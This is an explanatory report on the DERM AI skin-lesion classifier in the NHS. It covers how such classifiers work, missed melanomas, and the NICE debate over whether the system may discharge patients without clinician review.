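# AI in the diagnosis of skin lesions: consent, accountability and missed melanoma

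## How AI is used to diagnose skin lesions, and what a missed melanoma does to the patient

A skin lesion is any spot, patch or lump that differs from the skin around it. Most are harmless moles, warty growths or sun spots, but a few are cancers. Doctors worry most about missing melanoma, a cancer of the cells that make pigment, because it can spread and kill but surgeons can usually cure it if they remove it early. Software that reads photographs of lesions now helps to decide which patients see a specialist. The National Health Service (NHS) in England also uses DERM, a system from the London company Skin Analytics, whose "benign" result can send a patient home without a clinician looking at the image. DERM went live across 18 NHS trusts, the bodies that run England's hospitals, in October 2026, according to *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc,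 2026).

### From the GP to the microscope

Patients usually see a general practitioner (GP) first. If the GP examines the lesion and thinks it could be cancer, they refer the patient on the urgent suspected skin cancer pathway, and the hospital should confirm or rule out cancer within 28 days. For a long time, everyone on that pathway saw a dermatologist in person. At these appointments, the dermatologist examines the lesion through an illuminated magnifying lens (dermoscopy) and can ask about its history and check the rest of the skin. According to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and devices, a second route called teledermatology began in 2022, in which the dermatologist works from photographs.

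If the lesion still looks suspicious, it needs a biopsy. The *Textbook of Plastic and Reconstructive Surgery* recommends removing the whole lesion with 2 mm of normal skin around it and a cuff of fat beneath, so that a pathologist can examine all of it under a microscope. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Models for Estimating Breslow Thickness from Dermoscopic Images* (Santaniello, Rosset and colleagues, 2026) reports that the laboratory work takes at least three to ten days. Researchers judge both doctors and software against the pathologist's report, but the report can be wrong. In one study that Santaniello and colleagues cite, the first pathologist rated 13.2% of mole-like growths as more serious than an expert consensus did, and 9.2% as less serious.

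Most people in this queue do not have a dangerous cancer. Skin Analytics said that 6% of urgent referrals end in a diagnosis of melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma, another skin cancer that can spread. The figure appears in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, a record of the comments that NICE received on its draft guidance in 2024. More than 650,000 people joined the queue in 2023/24, and 120,000 had no answer within 28 days, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. This is why there is interest in software that can pick out the harmless cases.

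### How a photograph becomes a decision

The software is a classifier, which sorts an image into categories, usually by giving each one a score. Most skin classifiers are neural networks, which are not programmed with a description of melanoma. The software first shrinks the photograph to a small grid, often 224 by 224 pixels, then passes it through many layers of arithmetic. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later layers respond to the larger patterns they form. The last layer produces a score for each category, such as 0.71 for a benign mole, 0.20 for a warty growth and 0.09 for melanoma.

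Engineers train the network on thousands of images with known diagnoses. After each pass, a program adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly so that the right category would have scored higher. Labelled medical images are scarce, so engineers usually start from a network that has already learned to recognise everyday objects and retrain it on skin images. For *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, the dermatologist Lynch (2026) spent about twenty minutes retraining a design that Google published in 2015. (A CNN is a convolutional neural network, the standard type for images, and LLMs are the models behind chatbots.) The retrained network picked the right diagnosis out of six for 125 of 200 biopsied lesions.

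Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the service treats a lesion as suspicious. In the example above, melanoma scored only 0.09, so a service that acted on the top category alone would discharge the patient, while one with a melanoma threshold of 0.05 would refer them to a dermatologist. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also flags more harmless moles, so the choice depends on how bad one thinks it is to miss a cancer compared with flagging a harmless mole. DERM follows a cautious rule of reporting the most severe type when a lesion has features of more than one.

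Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 lesions, of which 50 are cancers. These counts are invented.

| | Cancer | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as suspicious | 48 | 285 | 333 |
| Cleared as benign | 2 | 665 | 667 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The 2 cancers that the test cleared are false negatives, or misses. The 285 harmless lesions that it flagged are false positives, or false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the test flags, here 48 of 50, or 96%. Specificity is the share of harmless lesions that it clears, here 665 of 950, or 70%. Negative predictive value is the share of cleared lesions that are harmless, here 665 of 667, or 99.7%.

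Negative predictive value can make a test look better than it is. An all-clear letter from this service has a 1 in 333 chance of being wrong, but a patient with cancer has a 1 in 25 chance of having it missed. Negative predictive value also depends on how many of the lesions are cancers. If 200 of the 1,000 lesions were cancers, the same test would miss 8 and its negative predictive value would drop to 98.6%. Clearing all 1,000 lesions in the table without looking at them would still score 95%. NHS England told NICE that DERM's negative predictive value was 99.8% where 2.5% of lesions were melanomas, compared with the 97.5% that clearing every lesion would score.

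### Advice to a clinician, autonomous use, and the phone at home

Moleanalyzer pro is an AI tool that gives clinicians extra information for deciding whether to biopsy a pigmented lesion. NICE left it out of the DERM assessment because it is not intended for sorting referrals. The clinician still makes the decision, so a melanoma is missed only if the clinician also fails to recognise it or drops a suspicion because the score was low.

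When an AI system is used autonomously, no clinician reviews the cases it classes as benign. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes DERM as a Class III device (the highest-risk class under European device rules) that is authorised to make clinical decisions on skin cancer without oversight. A hospital can also use DERM with a second read, in which a clinician reviews the image after the system gives its result.

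People who photograph a mole at home and ask an app or a general chatbot about it have no GP to filter lesions beforehand and usually no dermoscopic lens. Lynch asked two leading chatbot models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, about a thin invasive melanoma on an ear, using a close-up and a dermoscopic image. Both models called it a harmless warty growth and advised that the patient could go home. The gap between clinic and home equipment is also narrowing. Skin Analytics (2026) has announced DERM Zero, a certified product for autonomous assessment from a standard smartphone.

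### DERM from photograph to letter

The GP refers the patient as usual. Booking staff then pick out people who should see a dermatologist in person, such as those with several suspicious lesions or a history of skin cancer. One trust told NICE that this group makes up 10 to 15% of its referrals. The other patients go to an imaging clinic. According to Skin Analytics' *The world's most advanced AI skin cancer pathways*, staff there obtain consent, record the medical history and photograph the lesion using a smartphone with a dermoscopic lens attached.

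Some lesions drop out at this point because DERM cannot assess them. These include lesions under hair or nails, on palms, soles or mucous membranes, and lesions too large for the lens. In company data from April 2020 to November 2023, about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway were ineligible. A dermatologist assesses most of these from the photographs, as in ordinary teledermatology.

Staff upload the remaining images. DERM analyses only the dermoscopic images, so the history the clinic recorded does not affect the classification. A mole that has bled for a month gets the same label as an identical-looking one that has not changed in years. The algorithm is fixed, so it does not learn from the patients it assesses, though the company occasionally releases updated versions.

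The result is one of seven labels: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma (the most common skin cancer, which rarely spreads), intra-epidermal carcinoma (an early form confined to the top layer of skin), actinic keratosis (a sun-damaged patch that can turn cancerous), atypical naevus (an irregular mole) or benign. If the label is cancer or pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case on screen and decides what happens next, and may still discharge the patient. If the label is benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway and receives the result, with advice to keep watching the lesion and come back if it goes on changing or causes concern. NHS England expects about 30% of cases to leave the pathway this way.

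NHS England advises new sites to consider a second read until they are confident in their own procedures. It wants a second read for patients with black or brown skin throughout the three years of conditional use that NICE approved in May 2025, because few of the cases so far have involved these patients.

### Thickness, stage and survival

Melanoma usually begins in the epidermis, the skin's top layer. While it stays there, doctors call it melanoma in situ, and removing it almost always cures the patient. Once it grows downwards, its depth is the most important thing a pathologist can measure. The Breslow thickness is the distance in millimetres from the upper part of the epidermis to the deepest cancer cell. Santaniello and colleagues give the usual bands as up to 1 mm, 1 to 2 mm, 2 to 4 mm, and above 4 mm, with a further cutoff at 0.8 mm that affects treatment. Doctors use thickness, ulceration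 (a broken surface) and any spread to determine the stage. Stage 1 and 2 melanomas are confined to the original site, stage 3 melanomas have reached nearby skin or lymph nodes, and stage 4 melanomas have reached distant parts of the body.

For people in England diagnosed between 2013 and 2017, Cancer Research UK's *Melanoma skin cancer* gives five-year survival of around 100% at stage 1, around 85% at stage 2 and almost 75% at stage 3. For stage 4, NHS Digital figures published by the data company Statista put two-year survival below 46% for 2016 to 2020. Newer drugs have improved the outlook. In a worldwide study of advanced melanoma cited by Cancer Research UK, about half of the patients on a combination of two immunotherapy drugs were alive six and a half years later. The proportion was more than 55% for those whose tumours had a mutation in the BRAF gene and around 45% for those without.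 *Cancer Survival in England, cancers diagnosed 2018 to 2022* (2025) has more recent official figures.

The difference in survival between stage 1 and stage 3 melanoma is only a rough measure of the harm done by a missed diagnosis. A melanoma found at stage 3 may have grown fast from the start, and finding it three months earlier might have changed little. Some thin melanomas would never have harmed anyone, and finding them raises the stage 1 survival figure. The actual harm comes from the difference between the stage at which the clinic could have caught the tumour and the stage at which someone eventually does, and nobody can observe both in the same patient.

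### Late surgery and a wrong all-clear

The largest studies of delay cover people already diagnosed with melanoma. Derm.city's *Faster treatment initiation for melanoma linked to better chance of survival* reports on 153,218 American adults with stage 1 to 3 disease. Those who waited more than 90 days for surgery had worse overall survival whatever their stage. Waiting more than 29 days was linked to worse survival at stage 1 but not at stage 2 or 3. Cleveland Clinic (2017), the researchers' own institution, noted that the patients who waited longer tended to be older and to have more other illnesses, so the wait probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A newer analysis by Robyn Saw of the Melanoma Institute Australia and colleagues, covered by HCPLive (2026), also linked surgery more than four weeks after diagnosis to worse survival at stages 1 and 2.

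The delay caused by a wrong all-clear differs from a wait for surgery. A patient waiting for surgery has often already had the visible tumour removed at biopsy, and the second operation removes more skin around the scar. After a false "benign" result, the whole tumour remains, and the patient has no further appointment and a letter saying that the lesion is harmless.

There is little direct evidence on that second kind of delay. In an audit at Beaumont Hospital, *Malignant melanoma*, half the patients had waited 180 days or more after noticing a new or changing lesion before they sought help. Of the 17 who came within three months, 16 had tumours thinner than 1.5 mm, while 10 of the 19 who waited more than a year had tumours thicker than that. Longer delays went with thicker tumours, as one would expect, but the numbers are very small and people who wait a year may differ in other ways.

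The pandemic provided a rough natural experiment, since clinics closed and diagnoses were delayed by weeks or months. Gil-Pallares and Figueroa-Silva, in *Did COVID-19 lockdown delay actually worsen melanoma prognosis?*, found thicker and higher-stage melanomas once normal work resumed, but no sign that an average delay of three months had turned more in situ melanomas into invasive ones. *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Melanoma Diagnosis* also reported thicker tumours at a single centre in Serbia. In Belgium, however, *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on the Incidence and Thickness* found that mean and median thickness for 2020 and 2021 as a whole were very close to earlier years, and a Dutch population study found much the same. The Belgian and Dutch results probably deserve more weight than those of single clinics. They suggest that a few months' delay does little to the average melanoma,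 but that offers little reassurance to a patient with a fast-growing tumour.

### The claim that two weeks costs 20%

Skin Analytics told NICE that melanoma diagnosis delays of two weeks or more "are linked with 20% reduced 5-year survival", citing a 2007 study that it also lists on its website.

That study cannot support the claim. It compared 96 melanomas diagnosed from 1993 to 1996 at a rapid-access clinic for pigmented lesions, which saw every patient within two weeks, with 78 diagnosed in the two years before the clinic opened. The clinic's patients had thinner tumours and better survival, and the difference was far too large to be chance. But the study did not sort patients by how long they had waited. People in the earlier group waited 3 to 34 days for a consultation, so some of them also saw a specialist within two weeks. The counts are also odd, with 78 melanomas in the two years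 before the clinic opened and only 96 in four years at the clinic. Some later patients presumably reached hospital by another route. If those patients had the thick, obvious tumours, the clinic's results would look good however quickly it saw people.

The growth rate of melanoma also makes a 20% effect hard to believe. The Serbian paper gives a doubling time of about 94 days. If that refers to volume, and the tumour keeps its shape, two weeks of growth adds about 3.5% to its thickness, so a 1 mm melanoma becomes 1.04 mm. Over a year, thickness increases roughly 2.5 times, and a 0.7 mm melanoma reaches about 1.7 mm. Real melanomas grow much less regularly (some spread sideways for years, others thicken within weeks), but a year's delay after a false all-clear is still likely to allow far more growth than a fortnight in a queue.

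National figures also fit the claim poorly. Cancer Research UK puts five-year melanoma survival across all stages at around 95%. The company itself says at least a third of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas are found outside the urgent pathway, where waits are much longer. If a third of melanoma patients each lost 20 percentage points, the national figure could not exceed about 93%, even if nobody else died of the disease. The 2007 study is reasonable evidence that fast, well-run clinics are associated with better outcomes, but it does not show how much a two-week delay reduces survival. Anyone who accepts the 20% figure would also have to apply it to missed melanomas, where the delay can last months.

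### Other cancers that can slip through

Squamous cell carcinoma is about three times as common as melanoma in the UK, with 83 cases per 100,000 people compared with 26, according to figures Skin Analytics gave NICE. Surgery cures most cases, but a minority spread to the lymph nodes and some of those patients die. DERM can classify lesions as squamous cell carcinoma but still misses some. After almost 9,000 cases, a trust in East Anglia reported one missed melanoma in situ, two squamous cell carcinomas and one basal cell carcinoma. Another trust, after more than 12,000 patients, listed one missed melanoma in situ, two invasive melanomas in the thinnest band, two squamous cell carcinomas and one rare cancer. Over eight months, its clinicians had also informally noted missed or late diagnoses on the routes that did not use AI, including six invasive melanomas, four squamous cell carcinomas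 and a Merkel cell carcinoma that had already spread.

Merkel cell carcinoma is a rare, aggressive cancer that often looks like a painless pink or red lump. DERM has no label for it, so the system can only classify it as something else. If DERM labels it as another cancer, a dermatologist sees the case and little harm follows. But DERM's benign group includes harmless growths of blood vessels, which can also be red lumps, so the system could mistake the cancer for one of these. NICE has warned that developers have not tested technologies like DERM on all skin cancers, and that rare ones could go unnoticed.

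Melanoma with little or no pigment is hard to diagnose. It tends to be pink or skin-coloured, lacks most of the brown and black patterns that doctors learn to look for, and is easy to mistake for a wart, a scar or a basal cell carcinoma. Moleanalyzer pro's makers intend it only for pigmented lesions, which excludes these tumours. DERM can in principle label them melanoma, and a wrong label of basal cell carcinoma would still lead to a dermatologist's review. If DERM wrongly labels the tumour benign, only the patient is left to watch it, and it doesn't look like the dark, ragged mole that most people have learned to fear.

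## The view that a clinician should assess every patient

When DERM wrongly calls a melanoma benign, only the patient is left to notice the mistake, and many doctors think no patient should be in that position. In 2025 the British Association of Dermatologists (BAD) said that all patients should have some input from a dermatologist until there is more evidence. In practice that means an appointment, an assessment from photographs, or a second read of every "benign" result.

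### How firmly the medical bodies hold it

The British Association of Dermatologists (BAD, 2021) welcomed properly regulated AI, but warned that studies which left out palms, soles or darker skin could miss rare and serious diagnoses. In December 2022 it took a harder line, telling NHS trusts in a letter that a consultant dermatologist still had to confirm that a benign result was correct. Skin Analytics' *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022) reproduces the letter point by point with the company's replies. In July 2025, in the BAD's *Dermatologists call for AI roadmap to help tackle UK's most common cancer* (2025), Rubeta Matin, who chairs its AI group, was "keen to see" whether AI could safely cut the number of patients who need a specialist, though she thought better care was "not inevitable". The BAD therefore treats the requirement for a consultant's confirmation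 as temporary, and would drop it if the evidence were good enough.

Other medical bodies hold this view as a principle. They prefer the term "augmented intelligence" for AI that supports a clinician's judgement without replacing it. Under the World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025), a licensed physician must review all AI outputs, and keep final authority over them, before they affect a patient's care. Every autonomous discharge by DERM breaks this rule, however accurate the system is. But the same statement allows AI to work independently in "specific, well-defined tasks" under human accountability, and sorting moles could well be one of those. The association does not explain how to reconcile the two passages.

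In June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies calling for "meaningful physician oversight", though the most specific passage in its *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* is about insurers, which the AMA says should not let AI replace a physician when they decide what to cover. A framework in August insisted that doctors remain central to patient care, as Owens (2026) reported in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. A November policy, the subject of the AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, states that AI cannot hold a physician's licence.

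The American Academy of Dermatology's position, adopted in 2019 and revised in 2023, endorses AI that works in "harmony" with dermatologists. Jani, Sharma and colleagues (2026) set out the evidence for that approach in *Augmented Intelligence in Dermatology*. In the most striking study they cite, dermatologists working with a neural network found every melanoma and raised fewer false alarms. The study was small, and the doctors knew when they had the software's help. It also tested doctor and software together on each patient, so it does not show what a patient loses when the software works alone.

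### The lesion nobody photographed

A GP usually refers a patient because of one mole. A dermatologist who sees the patient in person can examine all of their skin, and may find that the dangerous lesion is on their back, where they have never looked. The dermatologist can also compare the mole with the patient's others, since one that doesn't match its neighbours is more suspicious. DERM assesses only the lesions that are photographed. Clinical experts made the case for full-body examination to NICE, and the lay members of its committee preferred face-to-face assessment partly because they thought it more comprehensive.

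The same experts conceded that full-body checks were "currently not practical", because the service doesn't have the capacity. Booking staff should also have kept the patients most likely to have a second cancer out of the DERM queue. NICE's committee didn't give a figure for how often a full check finds a cancer that the GP had not noticed, so it is hard to judge how much the remaining patients lose by not having one.

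This is a good argument for seeing patients in person but a weak one for a second read, because a dermatologist looking at the same photographs can't see the patient's back either. It is an equally strong argument against teledermatology, which the BAD's 2022 letter recommended as the better investment.

However, a reviewer of photographs can read the patient's history, which DERM does not use, and call in someone whose harmless-looking mole has been bleeding. This seems a stronger reason for a second read than the whole-body examination, but it gets less attention.

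### What DERM cannot name

The BAD pointed out in 2022 that dermatologists have to recognise more than 2,000 skin diseases. DERM can classify the common skin cancers, two types of pre-cancer and six types of benign lesion. The BAD feared that software that classifies so few conditions would miss rare cancers.

Skin Analytics replied that DERM doesn't need to identify every skin condition, because a GP has already suspected cancer and DERM's job is to separate the cancers from everything else. This argument is reasonable for most of the 2,000 diseases, which are not cancers, but weaker for a cancer such as Merkel cell carcinoma, for which DERM has no label. A dermatologist who sees an odd red lump can recognise that it fits nothing they know and remove it. In the company's figures for Birmingham and West Suffolk up to August 2022, DERM flagged the one rare cancer recorded at each site, but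 two cases are weak evidence.

The short list also affects people who don't have cancer. Some patients on the urgent pathway have an inflammatory skin condition, which a dermatologist would usually diagnose and advise on at the first appointment. After a "benign" result from DERM, these patients may move to the routine list instead. According to NICE, that list had a backlog of 441,000 appointments in July 2024, and only 63% were within the 18-week target. NICE's experts also questioned how much time the software would save if the same dermatologists saw these patients a few months later. The company responds that skin cancer takes up almost half of specialists' time, so reducing that work should also help people with psoriasis or eczema. NICE asked for data on both the urgent and routine lists while the NHS uses the system.

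In the studies NICE reviewed, DERM could not assess between 15.6% and 27.4% of lesions. These still go to a dermatologist, so the exclusions need not cause missed cancers. But someone has to recognise that a lesion is excluded, and this falls to the people taking the photographs, who are usually healthcare assistants, nurses or medical photographers. They have to decide, for instance, whether a spot on the edge of the foot counts as being on the sole.

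The exclusions also limit how much work DERM can take from dermatologists, who will still assess 70% of cases if 30% leave the pathway, as NHS England expects. That helps with the worry that doctors will lose skill, which the American College of Physicians raises in its guidance, according to Dermatology Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026). Doctors learn to recognise melanoma partly by seeing how strange harmless moles can look. With DERM they would see fewer harmless moles, but they would still see the ones it wrongly flagged, which are probably the most instructive.

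### Whether the patient believes the letter

NICE's lay members worried that people would not trust an all-clear from a machine and would go back to their GP. If enough did, work would move from hospitals to GP surgeries, and some patients would end up on the urgent pathway again.

Interviews with 21 people at four sites that offered DERM give this view some support. They were very satisfied with the service, especially its speed, but some said a professional's review was important to their acceptance of AI. NICE's assessors found that many people would like a face-to-face appointment as well. Clinical experts thought clear information about waiting times and accuracy would build trust, which is plausible. However, 21 interviews can't show how many people would go back to their GP. A count of repeat visits would be better evidence, and Skin Analytics said in 2022 that it tracks patients who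 return with the same lesion and records any whose second result is worse.

Distrust can also protect patients. A patient with a missed melanoma who doubts the letter and returns to the GP may get the cancer removed in time, while one who believes it will wait. A dermatologist's signature might reassure patients more, but this does harm if the dermatologist has also missed the melanoma. The trust argument therefore depends on whether reviewers catch DERM's errors.

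### Someone to answer for the diagnosis

The view can be held on principle, whatever the error rates. The World Medical Association says that final responsibility for a diagnosis "must always lie with the physician". The Canadian Dermatology Association's *Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Dermatology* (2026) also leaves the final interpretation to the clinician, who can weigh the software's result against the patient's history and circumstances.

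The argument for this view is that diagnosing a patient involves more than classifying their mole correctly. A doctor who says a mole is harmless has made a judgement about that patient. The patient can ask, for example, why bleeding doesn't matter, and the doctor may change their mind. A careless doctor can lose their licence. When DERM discharges a patient, nobody has made that judgement, and hospital staff can explain the decision only by saying that the system gave a low-risk result.

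Supporters of autonomous use reply that people are accountable for DERM. Skin Analytics says that local consultants agree how each trust will use it, independent auditors inspect its quality systems, and the company insures the service. Hospital laboratories already release many routine blood results without a doctor checking each one, and few patients object. The comparison is limited because a blood result normally goes to a doctor who decides what to do, whereas DERM's "benign" result goes to the patient and closes the urgent referral.

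The disagreement is over whether a patient is owed a person who has considered their case, or only people responsible for the system that did. Skin Analytics' *Response to British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2023) quotes the association's warning that AI had not changed the law on a doctor's duty of care. If that is right, a consultant could be answerable for an all-clear they never saw, regardless of who would pay compensation. That is unfair to the consultant and does little for the patient. A hurried second read has a similar weakness, because a doctor who approves hundreds of results in a sitting is answerable for them but has hardly considered any. People who want a clinician to assess every patient because patients are owed this consideration should want reviewers to have enough time, but they rarely say how much.

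### The queue

The most common reply to these arguments is that without DERM patients may wait weeks to be assessed, and that dermatologists make mistakes too. Skin Analytics, citing a Cochrane review, said that specialists find fewer than 92% of the melanomas they see. In one quarter in late 2022, 17,454 patients, or 11% of urgent skin cancer referrals, waited more than four weeks for a first assessment. England had 508 full-time-equivalent consultant dermatologists and 159 vacancies, according to figures the company gave NICE, and training a specialist takes at least seven years.

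The BAD's alternative is more teledermatology. NHS England objected that this draws on the same small group of doctors. A clinician told NICE that their trust still could not keep up after running a teledermatology service for seven years. Its routine list had passed 4,000 patients, and it was paying private providers to help.

The shortage of dermatologists is undisputed, but it is a stronger objection to some forms of the view than to others. Suppose DERM handled all of England's roughly 650,000 urgent referrals a year and cleared 30% of them, or 195,000. Giving each all-clear a five-minute second read would take about 16,000 hours a year, the work of roughly eleven full-time dermatologists, or 2% of those in post. The five minutes is a guess, but even ten would require less than 5% of them. Most of the extra work would probably come afterwards, because reviewers keep some patients in the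 queue whom DERM would have discharged, and those patients need further assessment. However, NICE's assessors estimated that review could raise the share of cancers caught from 95% to around 98%.

Seeing every patient face to face is not feasible for now. A second read by a clinician looks feasible, although NICE was unsure how it would affect overall capacity. The harm from waiting a few weeks is a weak reason to reject second reads, because a false all-clear can delay a diagnosis for much longer. The stronger capacity argument against them is that clinicians might find more cancers by spending the same time on patients in the routine pathway. NHS England told NICE that as many as 48% of skin cancers may turn up there.

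### The dermatologists' own interest

These organisations represent the people whose work is at stake. In its 2022 letter, the BAD recommended investing in teledermatology, which employs dermatologists. In its 2023 follow-up, it said that any doctor diagnosing these patients must work for the hospital and belong to its skin cancer team. That rule would have applied to the outside consultants Skin Analytics was paying to do second reads. The company pointed out that the BAD was relying on 2006 guidance, which NICE's advisers had since described as outdated.

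None of this makes the BAD's arguments wrong. Dermatologists are short of time, and few of their urgent referrals turn out to be cancer, so they have good reason to want software that works. NICE's lay members, who had no jobs to protect, were also particularly concerned about AI working without a professional's review. Skin Analytics sells the autonomous service, so its replies need the same caution. In interviews at four trusts, 18 professionals who had worked with DERM found a clinician's review reassuring, but would accept dropping it eventually if the data supported that.

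## The view that a proven system may discharge patients without a doctor

Some hospitals have already stopped having dermatologists check DERM's "benign" results. A trust in rural East Anglia began using DERM in October 2021 and ended these checks in September 2024, after nearly 9,000 cases, so that its dermatologists could spend more time on lesions that might be cancer. The clinician who described this to NICE thought the difference in risk between DERM and conventional care was probably "modest", and considered the current delays unacceptable.

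NHS England, Skin Analytics and several hospital clinicians also argue that DERM saves a dermatologist's time only if no dermatologist has to check its results, that patients also come to harm while they wait, and that the fair comparison is with the care people get now. Skin Analytics told NICE that autonomous use was "the only viable option to increase capacity", but NHS England said that an uncontrolled rollout would not be appropriate and wanted human review while each hospital got used to the system.

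### The demand on dermatologists

UK dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year from primary care, according to NICE. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of those turn out to be cancer. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* reports that urgent referrals rose from 159,430 in 2009/10 to 506,456 in 2019/20. Skin Analytics put the 2023 figure above 680,000, growing by 11% a year, while new training posts for dermatologists in England fell to 32. In 2023/24, 120,000 people, about 18% of that year's queue, had no answer within 28 days.

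The 6% leaves out basal cell carcinoma. Skin Analytics told NICE that this cancer is 2.4 times as common as melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma together, so at least 20% of urgent referrals probably have one of the three. In a blog post quoted in Digital Health's *AI could speed skin cancer diagnosis, finds NHSE report*, Julia Schofield, a consultant dermatologist in Lincolnshire, called AI "a neat solution" for diagnosing the benign lesions that make up most of the other referrals.

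### What a second read does to the savings

NHS England told NICE that a second read "may not be more efficient than a trust teledermatology clinic". Rough arithmetic supports this. Skin Analytics' *Autonomous AI* gives processing times of 20 minutes a case for face-to-face assessment, 10 for teledermatology and 5 for AI with review. The arithmetic assumes that these are dermatologists' minutes and that DERM labels 360 of every 1,000 patients benign, as in the company's model.

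Without DERM, reading photographs of all 1,000 patients takes about 167 hours. If DERM discharges its 360 without a dermatologist's check, the dermatologists save 60 hours. Checking those 360 at five minutes each would take 30 of the 60 hours. At two trusts whose data NICE considered, second readers overturned 40 to 50% of the discharges that DERM proposed. If 162 of the 360 (45%) then need a full ten-minute review, those reviews take another 27 hours, and the saving falls to 3 hours.

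NHS England's claim therefore seems right for hospitals that already run a teledermatology service, although a lower overturn rate would leave more of the saving, and the two trusts' figures date from 2023 or earlier. The claim is much weaker for a hospital that sees everyone in person, because moving from 20-minute appointments to photographs saves a great deal of time with or without a second read.

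### Cancers on the routine list

According to Skin Analytics, a third of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas are outside the urgent pathway, because a GP did not suspect them or did not think them urgent. NHS England's higher figure of up to 48% covers "malignancies" in general and probably includes basal cell carcinomas, which GPs normally refer as routine because they grow slowly. For melanoma alone, the 2023 study of DERM in use cites about 25%, including those found at follow-up appointments.

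These patients can wait a long time. In Newport, Wales, patients referred in early 2022 waited about two weeks for a photography appointment if their case was urgent and six to 12 months if it was routine, according to *Primary Care Skin Lesion Referrals Assessed via Teledermatology*. Hospitals also cancel routine clinics to make room for urgent patients, so a harmless mole on the urgent list can delay the diagnosis of a melanoma on the routine one. This is the best part of the case for autonomous use, because the present arrangement harms people who are never included in a count of DERM's errors.

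However, the NHS does not use DERM on routine patients' lesions, so these patients gain only if the hospital chooses to spend the saved hours on them. A more direct way to help them would be to put photographs of their lesions through DERM too, or to use it before the GP chooses between the urgent and routine lists. Evaluators from the University of Surrey and the consultancy Unity Insights interviewed staff at four sites, and staff at every site thought that DERM would eventually be best used in primary care. That would reach the cancers that GPs misjudge, but a much smaller share of the lesions would be cancers, and DERM's results on urgent referrals would not show how well it sorted them.

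### What to compare it with

A hospital clinician objected to the weight NICE gave to its lay members' preference for face-to-face assessment. The clinician thought someone should have asked these members whether they would rather have an answer in one to two weeks or wait several months to see a doctor. A member of the public said that where they lived, a face-to-face appointment could take six weeks and a biopsy result another ten, and that they would always choose DERM within a week.

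Others thought NICE was judging DERM against a perfect doctor. One respondent, who had co-written a study of DERM, pointed out that NICE had recommended many tests that catch a smaller share of cases. The evaluators from Surrey and Unity Insights thought it "highly unfair" to penalise DERM because nobody had good evidence about current practice. They had a point, since studies so far put DERM's accuracy close to that of dermatologists, though none was designed to prove the two equal. But without good evidence about doctors, it is also hard to know how accurate a system that matches them would be, so both need to be measured.

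The clinician's question also leaves out teledermatology, which can give an answer in a couple of weeks too. The British Association of Dermatologists told NICE there was no evidence that DERM added benefit to a well-established teledermatology service. Skin Analytics replied that face-to-face care is the proper comparison because fewer than half of urgent referrals go through teledermatology.

The association has the stronger argument, because DERM cannot work without a clinic that takes good photographs. A hospital that sees everyone in person would have to build that clinic before installing DERM, and its own dermatologists could then read the photographs instead. In a direct comparison that NICE reviewed, DERM cleared 73.3% of the lesions that were not cancer and teledermatologists cleared 71.9%. DERM's advantage over teledermatology would therefore be saving doctors' time, so the case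 for it depends on whether it really does.

### How NICE reversed its draft

NICE looked at DERM through an early value assessment, a quick process for technologies that look promising but have little evidence. In its 2024 draft, the committee recommended DERM only for research. NHS England asked instead for conditional approval, with data collected during ordinary use. A co-author of the DERM study argued that cancers are too rare for a trial of affordable size to prove equal sensitivity, and that such a trial might be unethical. A research team at the University of Birmingham agreed that more evidence was needed but thought much of it should come after deployment. The British Association of Dermatologists feared that NICE would propose a model of care "without thorough evaluation" of its effect on patients.

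Some parties then requested a resolution, NICE's procedure for complaints that it has broken its own rules. The committee had already found some acceptance among patients and staff, acceptable evidence of potential benefits, and known risks that the NHS had ways to reduce. Without reopening the evidence, the resolution panel decided that these findings should have led to a recommendation for use while further evidence was collected, under NICE's framework for early value assessments. NICE changed the recommendation and published the guidance on 1 May 2025.

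The reversal was about procedure. DERM passed a test designed for unproven technologies, so the guidance cannot support the claim that DERM is proven. The committee remained unsure whether DERM would free up any capacity overall, and the panel listed this among the risks.

NICE allows use for three years, in adults on the urgent pathway and within a teledermatology service. The conditions are:

- Skin Analytics must arrange and fund the collection of the evidence in NICE's plan, and confirm that agreements for it are in place.
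- DERM must have regulatory approval, including under NHS England's Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, which cover matters such as clinical safety and data protection.
- A healthcare professional must review the results of people with black or brown skin.
- The NHS must monitor DERM's performance regularly.
- Where necessary, services should add further protection, such as a national governance framework or a professional's review for other patients.

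NICE checks with the company every year that the work is going to plan, and may revise or withdraw the guidance if it isn't. When the work ends, NICE will decide whether the NHS can adopt DERM routinely. For this, it needs to know how DERM changes the number of referrals, face-to-face appointments and biopsies compared with teledermatology alone. In March 2026, NICE updated its description of the evidence it needs but did not change its recommendations.

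NICE's announcement, *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*, was more confident than its guidance. It quoted an official as saying that the technology "maintains diagnostic accuracy while reducing the burden on specialist dermatology services", and said that DERM could roughly halve referrals to dermatologists within the urgent pathway. The guidance applies that estimate only to lesions DERM can assess. If a quarter are ineligible, halving referrals for the rest would cut the total by about 37%.

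### Eighteen trusts in the South East

The rollout across the South East is the largest deployment of DERM so far. Stanciuc reports that it covers 9 million people and runs for three years. Twenty-five trusts in England were already using the system. The company's modelling suggests that the region could discharge up to a third of urgent referrals before a first outpatient appointment, which would free 13,500 consultant hours a year, or about 27,000 appointments.

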